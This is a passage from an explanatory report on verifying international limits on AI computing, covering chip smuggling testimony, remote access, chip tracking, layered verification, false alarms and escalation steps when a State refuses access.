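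To remedy this, Baker and colleagues propose setting the threshold for each route at half the forbidden amount. At least one route will then reach its threshold, however the State divides the work. But to detect half the amount with the same probability and false alarm rate, the verifier has to halve the measurement error.

### Evidence from chip smuggling

Undeclared chips are a practical concern. On 3 December 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged such computers were reaching China but maintained that NVIDIA had complied with export controls.

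The supply chain makes chips hard to follow. NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang explained that the company sells chips to computer manufacturers, which combine them with other companies' parts and supply the finished systems to data centres and cloud providers (Deccan Chronicle, *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips*, 2026). A list of NVIDIA's direct customers therefore does not show where the chips are now. Senators also asked about NVIDIA's sales to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

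American lawmakers also worry about remote access, since a Chinese company can rent computing from a data centre abroad without moving any chips. Location checks alone would not detect this, because every chip would be where its owner said it was. To detect it, the verifier needs information about the customers or the work they run, so all countries with large data centres would have to cooperate.

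The testimony shows that chips escape existing controls, but it gives neither the number that escape nor a detection probability for a future agreement. Export controls lack the routine access that verifiers would want, such as inspections from the factory onwards, and an agreement with that access might detect far more. But smugglers today mostly have to deceive companies and customs officers, whereas a government breaking an agreement could use its own agencies to hide the chips.

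Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so there are few places to start counting. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and improving distributed training methods let several smaller sites work as one. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a group that could contribute to a large training run. A verifier that ignored such sites because each looked too small could miss the run.

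### Whether several imperfect layers are enough

Supporters of layered verification argue that a State has to defeat every layer that covers its chosen route, since any one of them could expose it. Even a modest risk of detection may deter a State that fears exposure. If its loss from being caught would be three times its gain from success, a detection probability above 25% deters it, and two independent layers that each detect 15% of violations together detect nearly 28%. The State may also be unsure which layers work. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some methods, so that outsiders can test them and both sides can trust them, and keeping others confidential, so that a cheat cannot prepare for everything.

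But most of these layers are still proposals. Baker and colleagues expect that a State could get round the hardware layers until research makes substantial progress, and Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the approaches they review need years of development. Harack and colleagues consider rules on data centre computing unverifiable today but think five years of serious effort could change that. Until then, a verifier would have to rely largely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, the layers whose effectiveness is hardest to estimate.

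Limits on access could weaken most of the layers at once. A host government can stop interviews, keep its staff from meeting the verifier, and remove taps and sensors, much as Iran removed the IAEA's cameras in 2022. Chips that need regular licences are a possible exception, since they would stop working properly some time after the State withdrew. But withdrawal would give the State's engineers unlimited time alone with the chips, and Harack and colleagues warn that unrestricted physical access undermines all controls built into hardware.

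Secrecy limits what a verifier can learn even while cooperation lasts. Most designs protect trade and military secrets by releasing very little information, in some cases only whether the work passed. This makes it hard for the verifier to tell a violation from an innocent fault. Harack and colleagues add that a combination of methods may expose more secrets than any single method, so States may refuse the full set even if they would accept each method separately.

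False alarms make the problem worse. Suppose each of the six layers gives a false alarm in 5% of years, independently of the others. Then at least one layer gives a false alarm in 26% of years, and governments may learn to ignore the alarms. If the verifier acts only when at least two layers raise an alarm, false alarms drop to about 3% of years. But if each layer independently detects 40% of violations, the detection probability also drops, from 95% to 77%.

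The loss is much larger for undeclared chips if only two layers, such as whistleblowers and intelligence, provide evidence about them. If each has the same 40% chance of detecting the violation, the chance that at least one does is 64%, but the chance that both do is 16%. A rule that works well at a declared data centre could therefore make using undeclared chips much more attractive.

The verifier can treat a single alarm as a reason to look more closely, without waiting for a second layer to confirm it. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips. Most of these steps require more access from the host, and the more intrusive ones expose more of its secrets. A State with something to hide is likely to refuse, but an honest one may refuse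 too. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation, so that a State could not escape the consequences by keeping the verifier out.
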